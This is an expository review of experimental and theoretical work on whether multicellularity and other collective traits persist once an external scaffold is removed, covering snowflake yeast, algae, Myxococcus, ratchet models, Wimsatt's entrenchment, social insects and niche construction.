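Clustering may not reduce fitness in some conditions. Ducrocq, Laporte and Daignan-Fornier (2026), in *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity*, deleted *ACE2* from another laboratory strain and mixed the resulting snowflakes with otherwise identical single cells in equal proportions. After more than 100 generations without settling selection, the proportions had not changed. These snowflakes had never undergone selection for size, which may be one reason they did better than the strains in the earlier experiment. The growth medium and the genetic background also differed.

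In a large population, drift would remove such a neutral trait only slowly, but a fitter single-celled mutant could still replace it.

Ducrocq and colleagues then repeated the competition in yeast without *CLN3*, a gene that helps dormant cells start dividing again. This time the snowflakes rapidly took over. They resumed growth faster after each period without food, and their advantage disappeared when both types grew continuously.

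The advantage came from losing *ACE2*, not from clustering. When Ducrocq and colleagues deleted five genes for wall-cutting enzymes but left *ACE2* intact, the yeast formed similar clusters but had no advantage. When they broke up snowflakes with ultrasound, the separated cells still resumed growth faster than cells with a working *ACE2*. Losing *ACE2* raises the activity of another gene, which partly makes up for the missing *CLN3*. They therefore call multicellularity a "passenger" trait.

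This complicates the test for endogenization. If an experimenter stopped selecting for settling and introduced ordinary single cells, the snowflakes could outcompete them even if group living contributed nothing. By the definition that Doulcier and colleagues use for single traits, clustering might even count as endogenized, as long as no available mutation separated it from the faster restart. Introducing mutants that lack *ACE2* but still separate from their daughter cells would show whether the group itself matters, because these mutants would keep the faster restart without forming clusters.

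### Routes back to single cells

*Adaptation, chance, and history in experimental evolution reversals to unicellularity*, a 2019 study also by Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano, compares the reversals across lines. Changes that all lines share point to adaptation, differences between lines from the same strain to chance, and lasting differences between strains to history. Every line reverted under strong selection against clusters, so adaptation determined the general direction, while chance and history affected how quickly and in what way they did so. Adding some selection for clusters barely slowed the process, which suggests that a weakened scaffold may be little better than none if the opposing selection is strong.

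How easily a population reverts also depends on how many different mutations can cause the reversion. Kuzdzal‐Fick, Chen and Balázsi (2019), in *Disadvantages and benefits of evolved unicellularity versus multicellularity in budding yeast*, started with a naturally clumping strain. In such strains, an active form of the gene *AMN1* causes cells to destroy the protein that *ACE2* encodes, so daughter cells stay attached. The experimenters selected against settling by letting each tube stand for 45 minutes and taking a sample from the top, which they repeated for 28 days. Single-celled yeast evolved, and the cells they sequenced from all three lines had new mutations in *AMN1*. One sample contained two different *AMN1* mutations, apparently from competing lineages.

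Far more mutations can disable a working gene than repair a broken one. Yeast that clumps because *AMN1* works can therefore return easily to single cells when a mutation disables that gene, whereas snowflake yeast must restore *ACE2* or compensate for its loss. All the snowflake lines on agar still reverted, so needing a rarer mutation can delay reversion but does not prevent it.

Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues also found that the clumping ancestors recovered better than their single-celled descendants after freezing and thawing, and after exposure to hydrogen peroxide or alcohol. Without such stress, the clumping ancestors grew more slowly. Clumping could therefore persist after settling selection ends if the habitat is often stressful, but it would then depend on that stress as its external support.

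All these snowflake strains had a short history. Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano expect reversals to become rarer as cells accumulate mutations that help them live in a cluster but harm them when they live alone. *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits* lists the age and size of a change among the factors that affect whether evolution can reverse it. A rapid reversal after 60 days of settling selection is therefore poor evidence about clusters that have evolved for thousands of generations.

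### Reversion does not erase the past

Some of the single-celled yeast from the agar plates later went through settling selection again. Khey (2022), in *Genotypic and Phenotypic Evolution in Experimental Microbial Populations*, reports that these strains generally evolved clusters faster than the original ancestor had. Replicate populations of the same strain evolved clusters at similar speeds, but speeds differed between strains. Clustering depended on a single gene the first time and on several genes the second time.

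*Historical effects during experimental evolution of multicellularity in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (2025) suggests one reason for the faster return. Some of these single-celled strains produced multicellular offspring when they mated with themselves. The same strains rapidly evolved clusters again under settling selection.

A hidden copy of the old mutation would explain this. The yeast has two copies of each gene, and one working copy of *ACE2* is usually enough for the cells to separate. A strain that repaired only one copy would grow as single cells but still carry a broken one, and some of its offspring could inherit two broken copies.

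The trait had reverted, but the population had not returned to its original state. If selection for settling resumed, such a population would respond differently from one that had never been under that selection. An experimenter who checked only for clusters after selection stopped would miss this form of hysteresis.

### Algae without predators

The green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* has no multicellular ancestors. *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation* (Herron, Borin and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which five populations lived with *Paramecium*, a single-celled predator that can swallow only small prey. After 50 weeks, or about 750 generations, two of the five contained multicellular algae, while none of the control populations did. In a later test with a different predator, single-celled strains suffered about 2.5 times as much predation as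 multicellular ones.

The evolved strains differed in their life cycles. In some, most new groups began as single swimming cells. In three strains, the cells stayed inside the wall of their mother cell, and the groups released new groups of 4, 8 or 16 cells. These three strains released no swimming cells during the observations.

Herron and colleagues then kept the strains without predators for four years, or about 3,000 generations at the rate of the original experiment, and the strains stayed multicellular. Algae from a control population remained single-celled under the same conditions, so the difference was inherited. The temporary groups that ordinary *Chlamydomonas* can form in response to predators would not explain these results.

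However, isolating the strains also removed their competitors. Even after 50 weeks with predators, both populations still contained algae with the ancestral single-celled life cycle. If the experimenters had removed the predators from the whole mixed population, these algae could have taken over without any new mutation. In the separate cultures, a single-celled mutant first had to arise and then survive the transfers to fresh medium.

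The four years therefore show that the trait is reliably inherited, but not whether it could withstand invaders or whether living in groups is a disadvantage without predators. Mixing the groups with single-celled algae from the same population, still without predators, would test both.

The supply of invaders varies between systems, and a scaffold can maintain it. Under settling selection, the dairy yeast *Kluyveromyces lactis* also evolves snowflake clusters. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes a single-celled strain that evolved alongside them. It attaches to the clusters, sinks with them and grows faster than they do. If settling selection stopped, this strain would no longer need the clusters and would already be present to compete with them.

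### Social bacteria in a shaken flask

The bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* evolved its social behaviour long before any experiment. Its cells hunt other microbes and move across surfaces in swarms. When food runs out, many cells gather into a mound called a *fruiting body*, where some become tough spores. The cells organize this process themselves, but they need starvation to trigger it.

In 1998 Velicer, Kroos and Lenski reported on 12 bacterial populations that had spent 1,000 generations in shaken, nutrient-rich liquid. The cells did not starve, and the shaking kept them from interacting. According to *Hidden paths to endless forms most wonderful*, most of the populations became much worse at forming both fruiting bodies and spores. Even the ancestors form no fruiting bodies in the liquid, so the experimenters had to starve the evolved bacteria to detect the decline.

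Disuse alone probably doesn't explain why the bacteria lost this ability, because unused abilities usually disappear slowly. Suppose that one cell in 100,000 loses the ability through mutation in each generation, and that the loss doesn't affect growth. After 1,000 generations, only about 1 percent of the cells would lack it. The loss probably became common in most populations because the mutations responsible helped cells grow in the liquid, or arose in cells that were already spreading for another reason.

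A later experiment supports the idea that disuse was not the main cause. Its populations also had plenty of food, but they grew while swarming across agar. *Myxococcus* has two systems for moving, one of which requires cells to move as a group. Populations grown on hard agar, where they used both systems, largely kept the ability to form fruiting bodies, while those grown on soft agar, where they used only the group system, tended to lose it. Populations that fed on *Escherichia coli* also kept much more of the ability than those that fed on *Bacillus subtilis*.

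Whether the bacteria kept their ability to form fruiting bodies thus depended on conditions that seem to have little to do with starvation. Some genes may affect both growth and fruiting, so selection for growth in one habitat could damage fruiting while selection in another preserved it. In the yeast without *CLN3*, by contrast, a benefit unrelated to group living caused clusters to spread.

The number of genes involved may also matter. A fruiting body needs many working genes, and damage to any of several can prevent it. Snowflake clusters can result from a single broken gene, so further random damage will seldom separate the cells. A simple cluster may therefore persist longer without selection than a more elaborate form of cooperation, even though the latter has a much longer history.

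## Ratchets and generative entrenchment

*Myxococcus* can lose its fruiting bodies easily because they depend on many genes. But losing a trait is harmful when many other features depend on it or when cells have become worse at living without it, so a population may keep such a trait long after the original reason for it has gone.

A *ratchet* is a change that is useful inside the collective and harmful outside it. Cells that carry it do worse alone than their ancestors did, so they gain less by returning to solitary life. *Generative entrenchment*, a term from the philosopher William Wimsatt, is the degree to which later features depend on an earlier one. Changing the earlier feature does more damage when more features depend on it.

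A single mutation can be a strong ratchet even if nothing else depends on it. For example, a mutation that makes some cells die early might help a cluster break up and reproduce, but it would only harm a cell living alone. By contrast, the genetic code is deeply entrenched because cells use it to make every protein, but this has nothing to do with living in groups. Ratchets and generative entrenchment often occur together, and biologists who study multicellularity tend to call both "entrenchment".

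### Wimsatt's lock

In Wimsatt's argument, organisms develop in steps, and later steps use what earlier ones produced. A mutation that alters an early feature therefore also disturbs whatever depends on it. Most such disturbances are harmful, so selection removes most of these mutations and the early feature changes slowly. Meanwhile, evolution may add more features that depend on it. The argument predicts that some features change more slowly than others, but not that any are permanently fixed.

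Wimsatt illustrated this with an imaginary combination lock, adapted from one the economist Herbert Simon used. Suppose the lock has ten wheels with ten positions each. A burglar who gets no feedback faces ten billion combinations and needs about five billion tries on average. If each wheel clicks when it is in the right position, the burglar needs only about five tries per wheel, or about 50 in all. In Wimsatt's *developmental lock*, the wheels also click, but the right position for each wheel depends on the positions of all the wheels to its left. A burglar who works from left to right still needs only about 50 tries.

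The trouble comes when someone later changes a wheel on the open lock. Suppose the new position is in itself as good as the old one. Each wheel to the right now has a new correct position, and the chance that it happens to be there already is 1 in 10. If *k* is the number of the changed wheel, counted from the left, the chance that the lock still opens is

(1/10)^(10 − k)

| Wheel changed | Wheels that depend on it | Chance that the lock still opens | Tries needed to reset the other wheels |
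|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Certain | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 in 10 | About 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | About 25 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 in a billion | About 45 |

A burglar can repair even the worst change in about 45 tries, because failed tries do no harm. A lineage has to survive and reproduce at every step, so it rarely gets the chance to reset its other parts after a change. How strongly entrenchment blocks a change therefore also depends on how long a system can work badly without failing.

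### A model with two environments

Libby and Ratcliff proposed in *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity* (2014) that ratchets could stabilize early groups of cells. Libby, Conlin and colleagues modelled this idea in *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* (2016), using group cells, solitary cells and two environments that each favour one type. The environment that favours groups acts as the scaffold, and removing the scaffold means switching to the other environment, which penalizes groups.

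In each round, the population grows from 100 cells to 100,000, and 100 random survivors start the next round. At first, a cell has fitness 1 in the environment that suits its type and 1 − *c* in the other. One reproduction in 1,000 produces a beneficial mutation, with an average benefit of about 0.03. The cell gains the full benefit in the environment that suits it and a fifth of it in the other. In the version with a ratchet, a descendant that switches to the other type loses as much fitness as the mutation originally added.

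Suppose that group cells have accumulated mutations with a total benefit of *S* when the scaffold ends. In the new environment, the fitness values are

group cell: 1 − c + S/5

solitary revertant: 1 − S

so the revertant's advantage is *c* − 1.2*S*. Without the ratchet, the revertant keeps its fitness of 1, and its advantage is *c* − 0.2*S*. With *c* = 0.1 and a benefit of 0.03 per mutation, this gives:

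| Mutations accumulated | Fitness of group cell | Fitness of revertant | Revertant's advantage | Advantage without a ratchet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.906 | 0.97 | 0.064 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 0.912 | 0.94 | 0.028 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 0.918 | 0.91 | −0.008 | 0.082 |

Three mutations are thus enough to make reversion a disadvantage with a ratchet, compared with 17 without one. When the initial gap is 0.5, it takes 14 mutations with a ratchet and 84 without. At that gap, Libby and colleagues found no difference between the two versions in the time they simulated.

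As long as revertants have any advantage, the ratchet only delays reversion. The time they take to take over is roughly inversely proportional to their advantage, so in this example one mutation makes the takeover last about 1.6 times as long and two mutations about 3.6 times. In the simulations, populations that had spent longer under the scaffold took longer to revert, and some took three to five times the median. Without the ratchet, time under the scaffold made little difference to how long reversion took.

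Once reverting is a disadvantage, selection removes revertants even in the environment that used to favour them. In some simulations, group cells were still present when the run ended after 300 rounds. But this does not make reversion impossible. The model leaves out harmful mutations and any mutation that could undo the hidden cost of an earlier one. In a real population, a revertant might survive long enough to acquire mutations that reduce this cost.

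The ratchet can also work in reverse, because solitary cells in the model accumulate mutations that are harmful in groups. A population that has reverted should therefore become harder to return to group life the longer it stays solitary. The reverted yeast from the agar plates did not show this effect. It evolved clusters again faster than its ancestor had, but it had not been solitary for long.

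The ratchet also loosens one of the conditions that Doulcier and colleagues set for endogenization. In their model of hysteresis, the original environment has two stable states from the start. With the ratchet, solitary life is at first the only stable state without the scaffold, and mutations in the group's cells create the second. A test environment with only one stable outcome today may therefore have two after the population has spent longer under the scaffold.

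### Fewer ways back

Libby and colleagues also model a second kind of ratchet, which makes reverting mutations rarer instead of less useful. A lineage might lose a gene that solitary life requires, or need several mutations to revert where one used to be enough.

While the scaffold lasts, selection can directly favour group cells that produce fewer solitary daughters, because those daughters are wasted. If *p* is the chance that a new cell is solitary, and solitary cells cannot switch back, the number of group cells grows by a factor of 2 − *p* per generation. After ten generations, a lineage with *p* = 0.1 has 60 percent as many group cells as one that never switches. With *p* = 0.001 it has 99.5 percent, so reducing *p* further has little benefit. In the simulations, the switching rate fell from 0.1 to about 0.001 and then levelled off.

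Which of the two kinds of ratchet works better depends on the fitness gap between the types. A few mutations can close a small gap. A large gap takes much longer to close, but it makes each daughter of the wrong type a bigger waste, so selection against switching is stronger.

They can also reinforce each other. If the environment changes every ten generations and each type has an advantage of 0.1 in its own environment, a lineage grows fastest by switching type in about 20 percent of reproductions, but the benefit is tiny. Over one generation in each environment, a lineage that always stays in groups grows by a factor of 2 × 1.9 = 3.80, and a lineage split evenly between the types grows by 1.95 × 1.95, which is also about 3.80. If a ratchet reduces the advantage of solitary cells to 0.07, the factors become 2 × 1.93 = 3.86 and 1.95 × 1.965 = 3.83, and the best switching rate falls below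 one in a million.

Rarer switching in turn gives group cells more reproductions in which a ratcheting mutation can occur. Libby and colleagues calculate that, for a gap of 0.5, a single mutation large enough to close the gap can be up to 2.4 times as likely in these cells as in cells that switch every time they reproduce. Bourrat and colleagues regard the slower of the two kinds of ratchet as a form of trade-off breaking, because it depends on rare mutations that change which combinations of traits are possible.

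Some organisms would suffer from either kind. The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as single cells that gather into a slug when food runs out. The slug reaches new places, but its spores have to become single cells again to use the food there.

### Life cycles without a solitary stage

How readily a lineage accumulates ratchets depends on how its groups reproduce. Conlin (2018), in *Microbial evolution in changing environments*, modelled the spread of a mutation that benefits groups but harms the cells that carry it, in three life cycles:

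- If separate cells come together to form a group and later disperse, the mutation does not spread.
- If groups grow from single cells and release single cells, as the *Pseudomonas* mats do, it spreads only if the benefit to the group exceeds the cost to the cell.
- If groups split into smaller groups and never pass through a solitary stage, as in snowflake yeast, it spreads fastest.

A solitary stage exposes cells to selection for living alone, which limits how dependent on the group they can become. This counts against the idea that a single founder always helps a collective become an individual. Starting from one cell keeps the members alike, but if that cell must also live alone for a time, the lineage stays less dependent on the group.

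There is still little evidence for particular ratchets. Libby and colleagues' main candidate is the higher rate of cell death that repeatedly evolved in snowflake yeast, where it may help clusters break up. They suggest testing whether such a trait is a ratchet by having strains with and without it compete, once as clusters and once as single cells.

### Division of labour in digital organisms

Experimenters can observe many more generations in *digital organisms*, small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and so evolve by selection. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis*, Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) set up groups of digital cells so that a cell damaged its own genome by doing useful work. The groups evolved a division between cells that reproduce and cells that work.

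*Division of labor promotes the entrenchment of multicellularity* (Conlin, Goldsby and colleagues, 2023) used a similar trade-off to study reversion. Its digital cells could be productive or keep their genetic information intact, but could not fully do both. Multicellular organisms often evolved a reproductive division of labour, and single-celled revertants from these organisms tended to be less fit than their multicellular ancestors.

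Suppose that work ruins half of the copies a cell makes of itself. A solitary cell must either go without what the work provides or lose half its offspring. A group can live on what its workers provide while other cells, which have done no damaging work, produce the next generation. A cell that reverts to solitary life faces the trade-off again, so the division of labour is a ratchet. It also entrenches group living in Wimsatt's sense, because specialized cells are of no use without a group.

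In the simulations of *Adaptive evolutionary trajectories in complexity*, differentiated groups tended to persist but could still revert to solitary cells. This result depends on a trade-off that the experimenters built in. Specialization makes reverting disadvantageous only if solitary cells still face the problem that specialization solved.

Conlin's *The entrenchment of multicellularity* describes similar work with digital organisms and snowflake yeast. Changes in how harmful reverting mutations were and in how available they were both helped keep the groups together, and these changes could arise in a relatively short time. They correspond to the two kinds of ratchet in Libby and colleagues' model.

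### Dependence without a benefit

In all these cases, the group gains something from the change that traps its members. Research on proteins shows that a change can trap members without such a gain. UChicago Medicine's *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity* (2020) describes research led by Georg Hochberg and Joseph Thornton on steroid hormone receptors, proteins that join in pairs. The researchers reconstructed the ancient versions of these proteins and found that they worked just as well unpaired, yet the pairing has lasted 450 million years.

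Proteins normally have water-soluble parts on the outside, and selection removes mutations that make the outside oily, because such proteins fold badly. Once two proteins pair up, the surfaces where they touch are no longer exposed to water, so oily mutations there do no harm and accumulate. If the proteins then separate, these oily surfaces are exposed, and the proteins become unstable and clump together. In a database of hundreds of paired proteins, most of the contact surfaces had become so oily that a return to single proteins would be harmful.

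This *hydrophobic ratchet* requires only mutations that are neutral in the pair but harmful when its members are separate. A collective trait can therefore persist after its scaffold is removed even if it never benefited the collective, so its persistence is not evidence that it is useful.

Selection still acts on these surfaces. *An Assessment of Quaternary Structure Functionality in Homomer Protein Complexes* reports that the parts of a contact surface tend to evolve together, probably because this helps the proteins assemble correctly. Lineages can also sometimes escape the ratchet. In a related branch of the receptor family, the proteins stopped pairing and now depend on an added tail to cover the oily patch. Removing the tail does not make them pair again.

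### Are castes a point of no return?

Social insects provide evidence about irreversibility over millions of years. The biologists Jacobus Boomsma and Richard Gawne argued in 2018 that a lineage cannot return to solitary life once it has evolved permanent castes. A honeybee larva, for example, becomes either a queen, who cannot gather food, or a worker, who cannot mate. Neither could live and reproduce alone. According to Boomsma and Gawne, no lineage with such castes is known to have become solitary again.

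Many sweat bees live in colonies without such castes. A young female may help in her mother's nest, but she can still mate and may found a nest herself. DNA-based family trees indicate that several lineages of sweat bees have returned from social to solitary life.

Not every solitary population has evolved back from social living. The sweat bee *Halictus rubicundus* lives in colonies where summers are long and alone where summers are short. When biologists moved bees from a solitary population to a warmer part of Britain, some of their nests became social, so these bees had never lost the ability to form colonies. In another species, *Lasioglossum albipes*, bees from social and solitary populations kept their own habits when biologists raised them under the same laboratory conditions, so the difference appears to be inherited.

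A ratchet would produce the contrast between honeybees and sweat bees, but castes may not be the only cause. Lineages with permanent castes also tend to have larger colonies and a longer social history. Such castes have evolved only a few times, so there are few independent cases to compare. Lack of opportunity for reversal is a less convincing explanation, since ants alone have existed for more than 100 million years and include over 14,000 known species.

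Some ants have lost their worker caste, but they live as parasites in the nests of other ants, whose workers raise their young. These ants still depend on workers, although the caste was reversible. This supports a narrower version of the claim, that permanent castes block the return to independent solitary life.

### What entrenchment predicts

A biologist who sees that a trait has lasted can always explain this by entrenchment, supposing that many other features depend on the trait. Wimsatt's account makes this easier because it allows inferences both from dependence to persistence and from persistence to dependence. Using the second inference to support the first would be circular.

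Researchers have to measure how much depends on a feature separately from how long the feature has persisted, for example by changing it and recording what else goes wrong. Nearly all mammals, from mice to giraffes, have seven neck vertebrae. Changes in this number do occur in human embryos, but they often come with other serious defects, and few of the affected children survive to adulthood. The defects show that much else is tied to the number of vertebrae, and this evidence doesn't depend on knowing how constant the number has been.

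Separate measurements can also show where the simple version of the theory is wrong. If development works like the lock, its earliest stages should vary least. In many groups of animals, however, embryos are most alike in a middle stage and differ more before and after it. Some sea urchins have dropped their larval stage without much harm. An early feature is therefore not necessarily entrenched, and researchers have to establish case by case how many other features depend on it.

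The hydrophobic ratchet predicts that if mutation alone shaped the contact surfaces, amino acids would occur there about as often as mutation produces them. The two sets of frequencies are correlated but do not match, so the ratchet is only part of the explanation. Mutation produces cysteine, for instance, much more often than it occurs in contact surfaces, probably because cysteine can form unwanted bonds and selection removes it.

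An experimenter could test a scaffolded collective in a similar way before removing the scaffold. They would take lineages that have lived under it for different lengths of time, engineer single-celled revertants from each, and compete these against their own ancestors without the scaffold. If ratcheting has occurred, revertants from older lineages should do worse, and those lineages should later revert more slowly or not at all. If revertants from older lineages do no worse than those from younger ones but reversion still becomes slower, the reverting mutations have probably become rarer.

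More time under a scaffold need not make a collective more independent, though. Wimsatt also looked for entrenchment in factors outside the developing organism, and later features can come to depend on the scaffold itself. Manufacturers built more and more machines around standard parts, which made the standards harder to abandon. The *Pseudomonas* lines likewise adapted to the day on which experimenters transferred them. Each such adaptation makes the outside support more valuable, so a collective that has had the support for a long time may suffer more than a new one when it is removed.

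## Niche construction: collectives that build their own supporting environment

Depending on a support is less risky for a collective that makes the support itself. Beavers need the pond behind their dam, but they also build and repair the dam. This is an example of niche construction. *Niche Construction* (Odling-Smee, Lala and Feldman, 2003) defines the term very broadly, to cover any case in which organisms' metabolism, activities or choices change their own surroundings or those of other organisms.

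A dam can outlast the beavers that built it, so later generations inherit a pond as well as genes. Biologists call this *ecological inheritance*. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, point out that the pond alters selection on many beaver traits, from social behaviour to vulnerability to disease, for as long as it exists. For practical use, they narrow the broad definition of niche construction to environmental changes that are substantial and affect selection on some organism. In their account, such a change causes evolution only if a population then responds.

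Ecological inheritance makes persistence harder to judge. In models of ecological inheritance, populations respond to selection with a delay because a resource that organisms build up takes generations to accumulate or run down. A group can therefore seem independent of its former support while it still relies on what earlier generations left behind, as a team of AI agents might rely on its predecessors' files.

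### Inside or outside the group

A structure that a group builds for itself could count as either an internal or an external support. Bourrat's definition of endogenization requires mechanisms inside the collective, but three examples show how hard it is to decide what counts as inside.

In a *biofilm*, bacteria live in a sticky matrix that they secrete. Bourrat and colleagues note that this matrix is outside each cell, yet biologists count the similar matrix between an animal's cells as part of the animal. The boundary between inside and outside therefore moves during a transition to multicellular life.

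A termite colony passes on the ability to build a mound but not the mound itself. A young queen and king leave the mound behind when they found a new colony, and their offspring build another.

According to a controversial hypothesis that Bourrat and colleagues cite, shells began as a by-product of cells getting rid of excess calcium, and only later protected animals from predators. The ancestors of cuttlefish made shells on the outside of their bodies, while cuttlefish make theirs on the inside, where the shell helps them float.

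A support is therefore more likely to last if the group's own activity renews it and new groups can make it again. These conditions are a better guide than the support's location. The matrix, the mound and the shell meet both, but a pond behind a dam that no living beaver maintains does not, even though beavers made it.

### How waste could become a scaffold

A group may build its first scaffold by accident. Bourrat and colleagues describe how this could happen to cells that feed on a patch of food:

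1. The cells release waste, which gathers at the edge of the patch.
2. The waste traps them, so they can no longer move away to feed elsewhere.
3. As more waste gathers, the boundary becomes sharper and the cells inside form a distinct group.
4. Selection among such groups favours traits that help the whole group.

This is a scenario, and Bourrat and colleagues leave the formal models to future work. It is attractive because waste, unlike a matrix that takes resources to make, is a by-product of feeding, so a cheat gains nothing directly by withholding it.

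The scenario leaves open how trapped cells would reach new patches. Without a way to disperse, the groups would differ from one another but could not reproduce. Cells might also evolve to escape, since a cell that could slip through the waste would be the first to reach fresh food. *Design for an Individual*, a paper on how evolution forms new individuals, raises this problem for ecological scaffolding in general. Particles that can change the structure of their population may evolve to disrupt it, for example by dispersing instead of staying together.

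### Cooperation and group size evolving together

Formal models exist for a related process, in which organisms change who interacts with whom. *The Concurrent Evolution of Cooperation and the Population Structures that Support it* (Powers, Penn and Watson, 2011) simulates 1,000 individuals with two inherited traits. One trait makes an individual cooperative or selfish, and the other sets the number of founders it prefers in a group, from 1 to 40. Individuals form groups with others of the same preference, reproduce there for five generations, and then all disperse and form new groups.

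In a group where a share *p* of the members cooperate, the payoffs are

cooperator: p(b − c/2) + (1 − p)(b − c)

selfish member: pb

where *b* is the benefit of cooperation and *c* its cost, which Powers and colleagues set at 1. With *b* = 0.9, selfish members always do better than cooperators in the same group, which game theorists call a *Prisoner's Dilemma*. With *b* = 1.1, cooperators do better when they are rare, so both types persist. This is a *Snowdrift game*.

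Small groups formed at random differ more in their share of cooperators than large ones. Because groups with more cooperators grow faster, these differences help cooperation spread. Individuals that prefer small groups therefore tend to have cooperative descendants, and the two traits become associated. Cooperation raises the average number of offspring, so the preference for small groups spreads along with it. As groups become smaller, selection for cooperation becomes stronger, which again favours smaller groups.

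The simulated populations started with a preferred group size of 20. In both games, this fell to nearly 1 and almost everyone cooperated. Powers and colleagues then broke the association between size preference and cooperation by assigning cooperators to groups regardless of their size preference. They describe this control for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where neither trait evolved appreciably. Individuals that preferred small groups still created good conditions for cooperation, but no longer benefited more than anyone else.

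### Why small changes may not help

In *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Ryan, Powers and Watson (2015) extend the argument to other traits that change social life, such as punishment or a tendency to stay near relatives. They define an individual's *social niche* as the game it effectively plays once all such influences are included. In *social niche construction*, organisms alter this game and so change the selection on their own social behaviour.

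Suppose that an individual meets its own type with probability α and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Let *R* be the payoff when both partners cooperate and *P* the payoff when neither does. A lone cooperator gets *S*, and its selfish partner gets *T*. Meeting one's own type more often changes the last two payoffs to

lone cooperator: S + α(R − S)

selfish partner: T + α(P − T)

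With the payoffs that Powers and colleagues used, the population should settle at these shares of cooperators:

| α | Prisoner's Dilemma (b = 0.9) | Snowdrift game (b = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 100% |

In the Snowdrift game, every small increase in α brings more cooperation, so a preference for slightly smaller groups is an advantage from the start. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, increasing α has no effect on cooperation until α exceeds 0.2. In a group with randomly chosen founders, α is roughly 1 divided by their number, so the threshold is about five founders. Similarly, in the simulations, making groups smaller did not increase cooperation while they had more than six founders. Group-size preferences drifted until a preference for very small groups arose by chance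 and spread quickly.

The feedback can therefore fail in several ways:

- If groups start out much larger than 20 and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, drift may never bring the population to the threshold.
- If large groups have an advantage of their own, such as better defence against predators, this can prevent the drift. When Powers and colleagues added such an advantage, groups still became smaller in the Snowdrift game but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma.
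- If individuals cannot control the size of their group, those that prefer small groups do not receive the benefits.
- If two individuals do best by taking different roles, meeting one's own type more often can be harmful.

Powers and colleagues suggest a way past the threshold. Snowdrift-type cooperation could evolve first and make groups small, and the small groups could then support cooperation that requires greater individual sacrifice.

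According to *Design for an Individual*, one advantage of social niche construction is that it doesn't require a favourable population structure to exist beforehand. This is true of group size in the simulations, but Powers and colleagues still imposed the cycle of grouping and dispersal. Groups must break up before selfish members take over the mixed ones, and in nature the breakup might need a trigger such as a food shortage.

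A social niche that organisms have built can also disappear. Ryan and colleagues tentatively offer sea anemones as an example. *Anthopleura sola* lives alone and competes with unrelated neighbours for space. Its relative *Anthopleura elegantissima* reproduces by dividing, and its offspring stay close by, so neighbours are clones that share resources and fight other colonies. In this group of anemones, cloning has evolved and disappeared many times.

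In the model, small groups keep selfish mutants rare, but this structure might not last without new selfish mutants. Group size affects reproduction only through the share of cooperators, so selection would no longer maintain small groups if everyone cooperated and no selfish mutants arose.

### When a product joins reproduction

Young beavers that leave home cannot take their parents' pond with them. A support is more secure if each new group inherits it from its parent group. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) uses *autogenic transition* for cases in which parents come to reliably pass to their offspring something that arose within the lineage. The lineage and its product then vary, reproduce and undergo selection as a unit.

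Most products of a lineage do not have this effect. A duplicated gene can change how a cell works, but it remains part of the same kind of individual. Dams and tools usually remain part of the environment, even if they outlast their makers. Some products become separate lineages that harm their hosts, such as certain cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that spread from one animal to another. A product can also become part of how its makers reproduce, as the smooth cells did in the *Pseudomonas* life cycle.

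Rainey describes possible future cases involving AI. An AI system that shaped human lives but was not copied from parents to children would act only as a scaffold, whereas one that children inherited could become part of a new individual. Firms, another candidate, compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, someone could copy the system to a new site, where it could recruit people and produce a similar firm.

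These cases are speculative, and inheritance alone would not make them independent of outside support. If parents passed on their AI systems only because a rule required it, that rule would still be a scaffold.

### Is niche construction a separate process?

Many biologists accept all these effects but doubt that evolutionary theory needs a new process to explain them. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) sets out the dispute. Four critics wrote it with Laland, a leading advocate and co-author of the 2003 book, who now publishes as Lala.

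The critics count only selection, drift, mutation and migration as evolutionary processes, because these change how common genes are, whereas niche construction only causes such processes to act. When people took up dairy farming, for example, adults who could digest milk gained an advantage, and selection spread the genes responsible. A change in climate can also cause selection, but nobody calls it an evolutionary process. The critics add that selection systematically improves the fit between organisms and their environment, whereas niche construction can make it worse. For example, parasites that compete for a host's resources may kill the host sooner.

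Laland replies that farming is unlike a change in climate because it depends on what the organisms do. The environment and the population can then influence each other over many generations, which produces delays and momentum that an independent change would not. Laland also argues that organisms usually change their surroundings in ways that help them in the short term, which biases the direction of selection. Both sides agree that biologists can study these effects with standard theory, but Laland claims that they often overlooked them.

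The simulations by Powers and colleagues support the critics on the narrower point, since they produce the feedback with mutation, selection and chance alone. But the difference between a dam and the weather still matters for persistence, because beavers can rebuild a dam, or lose it if they stop maintaining it, and have no such influence over the weather.

### Destroying what the group has built

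When a group builds its own support, the structure it built may remain after the original scaffold is removed. The experimenter therefore also has to destroy that structure, leave the builders alive and see whether they rebuild it. With a biofilm, this could mean dissolving the matrix and returning the cells to fresh medium.

Rebuilding shows that the present members can make the structure, but not that later generations will make it too. A stronger test would let propagules found new groups where no trace of the old structure remains. Like other removal tests, it would also need to run for many generations and include invaders, here individuals that use the structure without helping to build it.

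The result also depends on the surroundings. If an experimenter washed away the waste in Bourrat and colleagues' scenario, cells in still water would soon surround themselves with more, but the same cells in a steady current might never do so. If a group does not rebuild the structure but its members continue to cooperate, they may no longer need it.

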